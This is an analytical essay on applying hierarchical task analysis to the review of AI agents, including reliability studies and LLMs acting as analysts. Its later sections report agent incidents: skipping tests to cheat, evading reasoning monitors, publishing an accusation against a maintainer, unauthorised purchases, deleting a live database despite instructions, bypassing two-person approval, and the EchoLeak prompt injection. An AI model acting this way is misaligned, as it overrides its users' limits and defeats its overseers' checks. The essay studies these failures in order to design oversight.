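People often look at the result first. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants checked the trace only if something in the final answer seemed wrong. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, ten ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The total was believable, so nothing about it prompted the others to look further.

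People who know a run went wrong usually search it from the beginning. Zhou and colleagues found that participants first skimmed the whole run, then went back to the start and checked the descriptions and screenshots one step at a time. In three runs of a cooking game, people saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the original mistake. The agent had kept working after the mistake, and they expected the agent to correct itself. Two experienced players skipped the step-by-step search and went straight to the important moments in the game.

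A hierarchy could give an inexperienced reviewer similar moments to check. If 64 calls form eight subgoals of eight calls each, the reviewer can check the state at the end of each subgoal and then read the calls under the first subgoal that failed. That takes at most 16 checks instead of 64. It works only if a mistake is still visible when the subgoal ends. A wrong list can look normal until somebody notices that an account is missing, so the reviewer may still have to trace the data back through several subgoals.

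Checking during the run can also shorten the search. Zhou and colleagues calculated where to place such checks from the probability that each step succeeds and the time it takes to confirm, diagnose and repeat steps. If $p_k$ is the probability that step $k$ succeeds after a correct state, the chance that the first error occurs at step $m$ is

$$(1-p_m)\prod_{k=1}^{m-1} p_k$$

In a five-step example, the success probabilities are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and every check or repeated step takes the same time. After confirming step 1, the user should check after steps 2, 3 and 5. The checks are closer together among the less reliable steps at the start. In a test with 48 people using simulated agents, checks placed by this method reduced task time by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end.

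The calculation minimises time and doesn't account for harm, so a reviewer of the deletion task would need another reason to insert a check before the agent deletes the accounts. The boundary before goal 4 is an obvious place for it, because the agent has finished preparing and the reviewer can compare the list with the warnings, objections and legal holds while every account still exists.

The form of the summary affects what people notice. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared summaries of finished tasks, participants recognised a wrong answer in 39 percent of cases with the flowchart and 65 percent with the list of requirements and assumptions. The graph in Trace2Flow did help people, but the errors and the display were different. The flowchart showed the main actions in order, and that order could look sensible even when the agent had misread a page or assumed a price. Trace2Flow's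 graph also showed how data passed between steps, and it helped most when the data went to the wrong place. Neither display helped much with an error inside a step that looked reasonable.

Each display came with different questions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Participants also spent longer with the list of requirements, nearly nine minutes per question compared with six and a half for the flowchart. Some participants found the list confusing because it separated the requirements from the order of events, and they went back to the full trace more often.

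The final study linked each requirement to the relevant place in the trace. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement according to its own record, so any error in that record could make the tick wrong. This may help explain why people who missed an error with the new display were more confident in the agent. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and overlook mistakes elsewhere.

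The same could happen with a hierarchy built from a trace. If a model reads "backup complete" and ticks "make the deletion reversible", the reviewer may never open the backup file. It would be safer to leave the goal unticked until someone has restored an account from the backup.

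## How well people and language models carry out the analysis

Two careful people could analyse the deletion task and draw different hierarchies. One might place the backup under "delete the accounts", while the other gives it a branch of its own. This difference in layout hardly matters if both notice that nobody tests the backup, but it matters a great deal if only one of them thinks of legal holds.

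In research on methods such as hierarchical task analysis, reliability means that analysts agree with each other, and validity means that an analysis matches the facts. Two analysts who both forget about legal holds can agree and still be wrong. Even a correct hierarchy is not useful if the reviewer would have stopped the same runs without it or has no time to read it.

### What novices get wrong

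In 2000, Patrick, Gregov and Halliday published two studies of students learning HTA. The 17 students in the first study learned its main features and then analysed either making a cup of tea or painting a door. Annett reports that the researchers scored the analyses on 13 criteria and found them poor, especially their hierarchies. Students in the second study received better training and wrote better analyses, though these still had problems. The improvement came in the groups that practised applying HTA's criteria and recognising typical errors.

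Most people know how to make tea, so it is unlikely that participants did poorly because they didn't understand the task. A reviewer of an agent's work may have to learn hierarchical task analysis and an unfamiliar database at the same time.

In *Skill components of task analysis*, Adams, Rogers and Fisk (2013) asked 36 young adults to analyse three cooking tasks and three communication tasks. Each person analysed one task before a short training and five afterwards. The first analyses scored low on every criterion. After the training, scores improved on some criteria but stayed well below 100 percent on others.

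In *Guidelines for Training Functional Task Analysis*, the same three researchers describe typical mistakes. Novices rarely wrote down how to tell that a person had reached a subgoal, and some still left this out after instruction. For the deletion task, a novice might write "send the warning" without saying how to check that it arrived. Novices also confused the goal of the task with the purpose of the analysis, and some changed the main goal the researchers had given them. A reviewer who shortened the main goal of the deletion task to "remove the unused accounts" would lose the part about accounts the company must keep, which is the best prompt for asking about legal holds.

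The students in Patrick, Gregov and Halliday's research considered few variations of a task when they worked alone, but did better on this point in a group. Two people reviewing an agent's plan together might think of cases that one person would miss, such as a customer who has two accounts or one who objects by phone.

### What experienced analysts leave out

Adams and colleagues also had eight experienced analysts think aloud while working from the same task descriptions. Their hierarchies were two to three levels deep and scored low on some criteria, which need not mean the work was bad. The hierarchy for the deletion task goes only two levels below its top goal, and a cooking exercise has no client whose problem would call for more detail. The scores show that practitioners depart from the textbook, but they don't show that practitioners would miss a serious source of error.

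Analysts on real projects take shortcuts too. Annett cites a 1998 survey by Ainsworth and Marshall of 30 task analyses in the defence industry. Only half stated a stopping rule, a third used no diagrams, and only a minority reported their recommendations and how they had derived them. Without a stated stopping rule, a reader can't tell whether an analyst stopped at "delete the accounts" because the risk was small or because time ran out. Ainsworth and Marshall thought the most insightful analyses came from the analysts with the most human-factors experience, which suggests the method does not replace expertise.

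### How far analysts agree

In *Does the process map influence the outcome of quality improvement work?*, Colligan, Anderson and colleagues (2010) expect two people who draw an HTA of the same process to produce very similar layouts, because the method specifies the structure. The training guidelines by Adams and colleagues give reason to doubt this. Some analysts listed all the top-level subgoals before breaking any of them down, and their hierarchies tended to be narrow and deep. Others broke each subgoal down completely before starting the next, and their hierarchies tended to be broad and flat. Experienced analysts also moved subgoals around as they worked and made different assumptions about what to include.

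Figures for reliability are scarce. One set comes from a British project that began by training people in common ergonomics methods. According to Annett, nine engineering students had up to four hours of training and practice in 11 methods, and a week later used each to evaluate a car radio and cassette player. Hierarchical task analysis took the most time, both as measured and in the students' opinion, and the students preferred interviews and observation. Annett credits this work to Stanton and Stevenage, but it appears to be the training study that Stanton and Young describe in *Is utility in the mind of the beholder*.

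The project then compared the students' predictions with what people did when they used the radio. HTA scored about 0.23 for reliability and 0.19 for validity, where 1 would be perfect. Checklists did slightly better on both, with 0.31 and 0.21. These scores are low, but the students were beginners. HTA also has no rule for turning a hierarchy into predictions, so its scores partly reflect how the students derived predictions from the hierarchy.

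Professionals often avoid the problem of differing analyses by working together. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* has two to four experts watch videos of an operation and break it down by consensus. This is a good way to catch omissions, but it produces a single hierarchy, so nobody learns whether the experts would have agreed working separately.

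### Whether it improves the result

Colligan and colleagues tested whether the type of diagram affects what people notice. They drew a flow diagram and an HTA diagram of a London clinic for patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin, with the same number of steps in each. Five pharmacists and two administrators who worked there circled the parts of each diagram that raised concerns about safety or quality.

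The seven people circled 11 concerns on the HTA diagram and eight on the flow diagram. All eight on the flow diagram were about clinical work, such as deciding the dose, while four of those on the HTA diagram were about administration, such as obtaining the list of patients. Only one person circled the same part of the process on both diagrams. This suggests that a hierarchy could draw attention to preparatory steps in an agent's plan that look routine in a list, but seven people are too few to establish this.

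Before they saw either diagram, the same seven people had raised concerns 17 times in an interview. Six of these were about coordination with other parts of the health service, such as getting information from a patient's doctor. Neither diagram covered that work, and nobody circled anything about it. The participants may not have wanted to repeat themselves, but a diagram may also narrow people's attention to what it contains. A reviewer with the deletion hierarchy in front of them might stop thinking about the support desk, where customers object by phone. It would be sensible to ask reviewers what worries them before showing them the hierarchy.

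Colligan and colleagues did not check which concerns were justified or whether the clinic became safer. Annett admits that this kind of evidence is missing for HTA generally. He suggests that the best evidence of its value may be that people have kept using it for 30 years. That is weak evidence, because a profession can also keep a method out of habit or because a client asks for it.

*Making ergonomics accountable* (Baber and Young, 2021) discusses Neville Stanton's long campaign for evidence on the reliability, validity and usefulness of ergonomics methods, and concludes that the field still has much to do. Related methods have the same problem. The review *Process mapping in clinical healthcare settings in low-income and lower-middle-income countries* found that researchers asked local healthcare workers to validate the final map in only 23 percent of studies.

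### Language models as analysts

In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 carry out a closely related kind of analysis using IDHEAS-ECA, a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for estimating how likely operators are to fail. The analyst has to write a narrative of the scenario, establish a timeline and analyse the task before identifying the ways people could fail. The model invented two scenarios about a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, then analysed both. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

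The model's output showed extensive knowledge of nuclear plants. Its scenarios were coherent, with realistic alarms and procedures, and its analysis had the expected sections. But the experts found that it had skipped the narrative, the timeline and the task analysis, and had gone straight to a list of six failures. It also listed cooling the reactor's coolant and lowering its pressure as separate items. Operators alternate between these actions because each affects the other, so analysts commonly treat them as one event, and an HTA would show them as a loop. The model also mixed in terms from other methods and drew conclusions about the "dominant" failure modes before calculating any probabilities.

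This was a single analysis by a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and no human analyst did the same work for comparison. Hildebrandt and Arigi describe telling the model which method to use, but not giving it the manual, so some of the errors might have been easy to prevent. The omission of the task analysis is still a warning for reviewers of agents, because a model could write a fluent list of possible errors for the deletion agent's eight calls without checking which operations were missing, and a reader who didn't know the method would have no reason to object.

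An earlier system, *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has language models do the task analysis as a separate stage, divided among four agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One describes the task, its objectives and typical errors, and the others cover the context, the mental activities involved and the limits on time. A model then uses their output to classify the case, an expert accepts or corrects the classification, and the system looks up an error probability in a database. Xiao and colleagues call the first stage "task decomposition", but it divides the analysis into topics more than it breaks the task into nested operations.

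The researchers scored only the classification and did not score the decomposition. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five, which is generous. They also tested whether the four agents helped the model identify the main influence on performance. In one set of cases, when the agents changed whether the model's answer was correct, they made it worse 57 percent of the time. In another set, every such change was an improvement. A decomposition that sounds reasonable can therefore still cause errors in the next stage.

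Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, responds to such problems by giving the model less freedom. Each step of the method gets a "contract" that states what the model needs before it starts, which sources it may use, what it must produce and when it must stop. The model has to give evidence for each claim or mark it as unsupported. Adapted to HTA, a contract for one step might look like this:

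```
Step               Break down goal 1, "establish which accounts may go"
Required input     The agreed goal; the tool descriptions
Permitted sources  Company documents and interviews, not general knowledge
Output             Suboperations, each with its feedback and a source
Missing evidence   Mark the claim "unsupported" and do not fill the gap
Stop if            Nobody has stated which accounts the company must keep
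Review             A person accepts or rejects each suboperation
```

A model that followed this contract would have to ask which accounts the company must keep, and the answer might reveal the legal holds. But whoever wrote the stop condition already knew to ask this question. Contracts are better at preventing invented facts and skipped steps than at revealing a risk that nobody has considered. Hildebrandt illustrates the proposal with an example but does not test it.

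Nobody seems to have published a test in which a model released in 2026 writes an HTA and experts score the hierarchy. Newer models may well avoid the mistakes that the nuclear experts found, especially if they are given the manual. Until somebody tests this, a company should treat a model's HTA as a draft.

### What the analysis costs

Models can save much of the work of drafting an analysis. KRAIL took about 100 seconds per case, far less than a PhD student needed to classify the same material by hand. That comparison leaves out the time an expert needs to review the output, which is still considerable.

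For example, suppose a person would spend three hours interviewing the people affected by the deletion task, two hours drafting the hierarchy and one hour checking it. If a model drafts the hierarchy in a minute, the interviews still take three hours, but the total falls from six hours to about four. If the person needs two hours to check a draft they didn't write, the total is about five.

People can also be tempted to check less when time is short. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people had 30 minutes to complete a data-analysis task with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had designed the task to provoke label leakage, an error in which the data given to a predictive model contain the answer it is supposed to predict. Eleven of the 20 submitted notebooks contained this error, or 11 of the 15 that presented a trained model. The study did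 not involve HTA, and because the task was designed to provoke the error, the results are weak evidence of how common it is. But they show that a person's involvement does not guarantee a careful check, even with a fairly recent model.

How much work it takes to check an analysis also depends on the draft. If a model lists 60 operations where 12 would do, the reviewer has to do work that the model should have done. Applying the P × C rule before the review would help. Listing a source beside each operation would also help, because the reviewer could open the source instead of searching for it again.

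### A trial of agreement on agents' plans

A reliability trial could use 30 plans for tasks such as database clean-ups, bookings and software changes. Half would contain a planted fault, such as a missing check or the wrong list, and the rest would be sound. Experienced analysts, newly trained engineers and several current models would each receive the request, the tool descriptions and the agent's permissions. They would work alone and write a hierarchy before seeing the agent's plan. They would then mark each operation in their hierarchy as covered by a tool call or missing.

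The comparison should ignore layout. Judges who did not know the authors would match operations that had the same goal, whatever their wording or position. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of bottom-level operations from two analysts, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one hierarchy has 12 operations and the other has 10, with 8 in common, the overlap is 8/14, or about 0.57. Where only one analyst had divided an operation, the judges would compare the level above.

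Agreement on what is missing needs a different measure, because most operations will have a call. Suppose that two analysts judge the same list of operations and each marks 90 percent as covered. Even if they did so at random, they would agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

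$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

An observed agreement of 88 percent sounds high, but here it gives a kappa of only 0.33.

The experimenters could measure validity with signal detection theory, as Stanton and Baber recommend. This method counts false alarms as well as hits. The Trace2Flow experiment included no sound runs, so false alarms could not be counted. The experimenters should also run the plans on copies of the databases, because an analyst might find a real fault that nobody had planted.

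Some analysts should correct a model's draft instead of writing their own. They would probably agree with one another more simply because they started from the same text, so the experimenters would have to count the faults that remained. The experimenters should record drafting and checking times separately. Each model should analyse every plan several times to show how much its answers vary.

A few tasks could lack a document that the analyst needs, such as the register of legal holds. Hildebrandt suggests test cases of this kind, in which the correct answer is to report the gap. They would be especially informative about the models, which might agree closely with one another because they all filled the gap with the same plausible assumption.

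## Whether the method's assumptions hold for AI agents

An analyst could follow every step of HTA correctly and still learn little about an agent, if the method depends on facts about human operators that are not true of language models. Using it to review agents involves four assumptions:

1. Every step serves a goal that the reviewer can state.
2. The agent will carry out what the reviewer approved.
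3. The agent's failures take forms that people know in advance.
4. Somebody can specify the task before it starts.

Each of these assumptions sometimes fails for people too. The important questions are which faults a reviewer would miss when an assumption fails, and whether some change to the method can make up for the failure.

### Steps and the goals behind them

An analyst who doesn't understand why an operator opened a valve can ask. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, so the analyst can read an explanation without asking for one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) treat this reasoning as useful evidence in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which proposes a framework for investigating harm involving agents. In one evaluation, for example, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But they warn that the written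 reasoning may not match the reasoning that produces the action, and that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide such behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model OpenAI released in September is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, although this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors.

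An agent may also pursue something nobody assigned. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 failure modes. In one incident, an agent submitted code to a software project, and the maintainer rejected it because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination, although the task of contributing code required neither.

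HTA can handle such a case because Annett's hierarchy describes the task, whether a person or a machine performs it. The reviewer therefore asks whether a step serves a goal that the task's stakeholders have agreed on. The post about the maintainer served no such goal. The reviewer can report a step with no parent goal as a finding, and stop it, without determining what the agent wanted.

Wang and colleagues also defined their failure modes by what the source reports showed, without guessing at motives. The most common, found in 261 of the 695 incidents, was "boundary violation", in which an agent reaches further or does more than the user asked. In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In an HTA of his request, the goal would be to know where eggs are cheap, and no step would be a purchase. Many of the other incidents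 involved a single faulty output, such as an altered photograph, where a task hierarchy would add little. Public reports also can't show how common a failure is in ordinary use.

A step is harder to judge when it serves another goal besides the agreed one. Suppose the deletion agent exports its backup to a storage service outside the company. The export belongs under "make the deletion reversible", so a reviewer who only looked for a parent goal would approve it. Only the destination, an argument of the call, shows that something may be wrong. The reviewer also has to ask what else a call makes possible, such as letting people outside the company read the file.

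An agent might do a check badly on purpose, for example by reading only half the replies. The trace could look the same as if the agent had been careless. In both cases, the reviewer needs feedback from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the mail server's count of replies received.

### When the agent changes course

Human-factors specialists distinguish work as imagined, which is what should happen under normal conditions, from work as done. HPOG explains that people adjust a procedure to suit the equipment, time and resources they have. Without support, these adjustments can turn into shortcuts and habits that lead to errors. If everyone acknowledges that work as done differs from work as imagined, people can adjust the work safely.

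Agents depart from their plans too, as Oota and colleagues found, and sometimes they should. Suppose 60 of the warnings bounce on the second day. An agent that looks for another way to reach those owners serves the goal better than one that waits 14 days, as its proposed plan says. But if the reviewer has approved only the eight lines, the agent that waits is the only one doing what the reviewer allowed.

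The reviewer could instead approve conditions and limits, and leave the agent free to choose its steps within them. For the deletion task, the approval might look like this:

```
Goal          Remove accounts unused for two years
Conditions    The warning reached the owner at least 14 days ago
              No objection, no legal hold, no activity since the warning
Limits        At most 400 accounts, in batches of 10
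              No email to customers except the approved warning
Review again  If more than 5 percent of the warnings bounce
              If the list grows
              If the agent needs a tool that the reviewer has not seen
```

If 60 of the 400 warnings bounced, the agent would have to stop and propose what to do next. It could still run any number of queries, or draft the warning before exporting the backup.

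Such limits work only if the agent can't override them. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against others. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Even a barrier outside the prompt can fail. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours. The limit of ten accounts per batch should therefore be built into the deletion tool, and the agent should have its own login with only the rights it needs.

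Software also has to hold back any call that would break a limit. In another incident, an agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to read an alert and respond. Software can count bounced emails or flag an unfamiliar tool, but it can't easily detect that the agent has started to interpret "unused" differently. A reviewer would find such a change only by checking some of the accounts.

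Reviewing again also takes time. If each of the three triggers occurs in 15 percent of runs, independently of the others, about 39 percent of runs will come back to the reviewer at least once:

$$1 - 0.85^3 \approx 0.39$$

At 20 minutes per trigger, that adds an average of nine minutes per run. The delay may matter more than the reviewer's time. If the agent stops on Friday evening and the reviewer answers on Monday, the agent's last check for customer activity is nearly three days old, so it has to check again.

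More triggers would catch more departures, but would also give people more reason to approve without reading. Wang and colleagues list approving without reading among the ways an approval step can fail. Another is that the operation that matters doesn't require approval. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request worded as routine administration, and nobody had to approve the export. The P × C rule can help a company decide where to place its triggers. In the deletion task, the triggers should be strict around the deletion and looser around drafting the warning.

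### Whether human errors predict an agent's errors

Annett refers analysts to the psychologist James Reason's classification of human error. Reason built on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who distinguished performance based on practised skill, on rules and on knowledge. Many human errors, such as forgotten steps, come from limited memory and attention.

Agents can miss steps too, but some of their failures are unlike those of a forgetful or distracted operator. The agent described earlier, which couldn't read a set of receipts, made up the figures. Agents may also obey instructions that someone has planted in the material they read, an attack known as prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private information, without the user doing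 anything. Researchers reported the problem and Microsoft fixed it.

The deletion agent would be exposed to this when it collects the replies (operation 2.3). One of the 400 recipients could send a reply with a hidden instruction to delete every account. A reviewer using the usual error modes would ask whether the agent might miss or misread a reply, but might not ask whether it could follow instructions in one.

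Ezell and colleagues keep the general approach of human-factors analysis without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind. They use "cognitive error" for an observable flaw in an agent's output or behaviour, and sort these errors by the function that failed. Their example is an agent that uses the payment service Stripe to add payments to a website. The last column applies the same four functions to the deletion task.

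| Function | Error in the payment task | Possible error in the deletion task |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Overlooks part of the existing code and plans to duplicate it | Misses the second page of replies |
| Understanding | Doesn't realise that subscriptions need repeated billing | Counts a paying subscriber as unused |
| Decision-making | Builds its own card form instead of using Stripe's safer one | Deletes every account at once when it could work in batches |
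| Action execution | Leaves out the code for handling errors | Passes list A to the deletion tool |

These functions fit the parts of an HTA fairly well. Observation and understanding relate to an operation's input and feedback, and action execution relates to its action. Decision-making belongs mostly to the HTA plan, which determines what the agent does next.

Knowing the category alone may not be enough to find a remedy. In the EchoLeak case, the assistant may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have recognised them and obeyed anyway. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell which from the public information. So they also look for causes in the system, such as its training or the code that connects the model to its tools, and in the context, such as the information it receives. The connecting code had not filtered out the malicious email, and the assistant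 had access to an inbox that outsiders could write to. A company can fix either problem without knowing how the model interpreted the email.

A reviewer can cover these failures by adding two questions to the usual ones. For each input, the reviewer asks who could have written it. In operation 2.3, anyone who can email that address could have, so the part of the system that reads replies should not be able to delete accounts. For each output, the reviewer asks whether it would look the same if the agent had made it up. A summary reporting 388 deletions would look the same, so the number should come directly from the database.

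New questions will help only if agents keep failing in similar ways. Some evidence suggests that they do. Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 280 records that their original search had not picked up and found 23 relevant incidents. All 23 fitted the 12 existing failure modes, but the modes are very broad. "Boundary violation" includes both the purchase of the eggs and an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph. A reviewer who knows that an agent may do too much still has to work out what that could mean in a particular task. The study classified failures that people had already noticed and did not test whether its categories help predict new ones.

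Some failures also build up over many steps, none of which looks serious. Wang and colleagues describe an agent based on Anthropic's Claude that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away goods, until the business went broke. A reviewer might have approved any one of the discounts, but could have seen the problem more easily by checking every few days whether the agent was meeting the parent goal of making a profit.

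### Events that nobody foresaw

The most basic objection to HTA comes from cognitive work analysis, a rival approach that Rasmussen and his colleagues began developing in the 1960s at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, recounts that the group first tried to make nuclear equipment more reliable, but found that accidents still happened with excellent equipment. They then studied 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport. Human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents. The errors arose in unfamiliar situations that the designers could not have anticipated, so nobody could have given the workers a procedure to follow. In nearly all cases, however, the workers could have coped if they had known the true state of the system.

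A study of accidents can't show how often procedures prevented one, so it may make procedures look less useful than they are. It does show why a description of the expected steps may fail when people need it most. The engineer Kim Vicente, who wrote an influential account of cognitive work analysis in 1999, had earlier compared the approaches in *Task Analysis, Cognitive Task Analysis, Cognitive Work Analysis*, which links them to changes in work. Nineteenth-century methods suited manual labour, and traditional task analysis followed when jobs began to demand more than physical effort.

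Cognitive work analysis describes constraints, the limits people must respect for the system to work well. Within those limits, they can choose their own steps. The difference matters in the deletion task if the mail server breaks down from day 5 to day 8 and loses every reply sent then. An agent following the HTA plan would find no objections from those days and carry on. With this constraint instead, it would have to stop, even though nobody foresaw the breakdown: "Delete an account only if the owner has had 14 days in which an objection could reach the company."

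The analyst begins with the system that people work on. *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2018) quotes a remark by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, that supports this: an ant is quite simple, and its behaviour looks complex largely because its environment is. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, explain how to describe such an environment at five levels. Vicente advises leaving activities out of this description altogether. For the customer database, it might look like this:

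| Level | Customer database |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Serve customers, and keep their data only as long as there is a reason to |
| Values and priorities | Protecting an active account matters more than saving storage |
| Functions | Billing, contact with customers, preservation of legal records |
| Processes | Deletion, restoration, the nightly copy from the mailing system |
| Physical objects | Database server, mail server, backup store |

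This analysis includes the nightly copy, which would restore the deleted accounts, because the copy is part of the system. The HTA would include it only if someone asked what could undo the deletion. But an analyst who has never heard of legal holds may miss them with either method.

Defenders of HTA can reply that the objection applies mainly to fixed procedures. HTA starts from goals, and its plans can contain conditions, though the writer has to anticipate them. *Perceptual control and feedback control in the analysis of complex tasks* combines HTA with perceptual control theory to adapt it to changing situations. The theory explains behaviour as an effort to keep what a person perceives close to a desired state. The paper shows how the combined method might apply to a real control task.

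Another reply is that the two approaches answer different questions. Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis*, applied both to software for planning military helicopter missions. They found the results entirely different but highly complementary, and recommend using both methods. Vicente's later work also allows a role for task analysis. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente (2007), in *A theoretical note on the relationship between work domain analysis and task analysis*, explain that work domain analysis identifies everything the system's structure allows any actor to do, while task analysis describes how human or automated actions lead from the current state to the desired one. In the deletion task, the description of the database would show that an account can return after deletion, and the HTA would show where the agent should check for this.

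Using both methods takes more work. Naikar and colleagues describe cognitive work analysis as time-consuming even for experts, and say it was generally used only by people who had helped develop it or could learn from those experts. Naikar reports that interfaces based on its ideas have outperformed existing ones in controlled experiments, but that newer uses, such as designing teams, lack this kind of evidence. A reviewer with ten minutes can't do a full analysis. But the company could describe its database once and use the description to review every agent that works on it, whereas each new task needs its own HTA.

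### Which tasks suit the method

The University of Cape Town's course notes *Hierarchical Task Analysis (HTA)* (2010) recommend HTA for tasks that people do in much the same way each time. Routine administration, such as clearing out accounts or paying invoices, is like this, and the company can reuse the hierarchy. The main danger is that people stop checking after many runs without trouble. Wang and colleagues found cases in which an agent's access outlasted the reason for granting it, so approval for the quarterly deletion should expire when the run ends.

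Open-ended research suits HTA less well. If a company asks an agent to find out why customers leave, the agent can't list its steps in advance, because each result may raise a new question. The goal may change too, for instance if most customers leave because of one faulty product. A detailed hierarchy would soon be out of date. However, some parts of the work recur, such as finding a source, checking a claim and recording the evidence. The University of Cape Town has its students write an HTA for finding information on the web. The reviewer could use HTA for these recurring parts and set limits on the rest. Reading public reports seldom does much harm, so the reviewer should concentrate on the points where the agent wants to contact customers, spend money or publish something.

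HTA fits worst when many agents work on the same data without a common goal. It can describe a team, as Annett's naval example shows, but the members of that team share a goal. Suppose one agent deletes unused accounts, another merges duplicates and a third restores accounts at customers' request. Each could follow its approved hierarchy and still undo the others' work. The number of pairs that might interfere with each other grows from three with three agents to 190 with 20, and no reviewer could compare all the plans each time one changed. A rule in the database, such as "no agent may delete an account with an open request", would apply to every agent, including any agent that another creates during the run.
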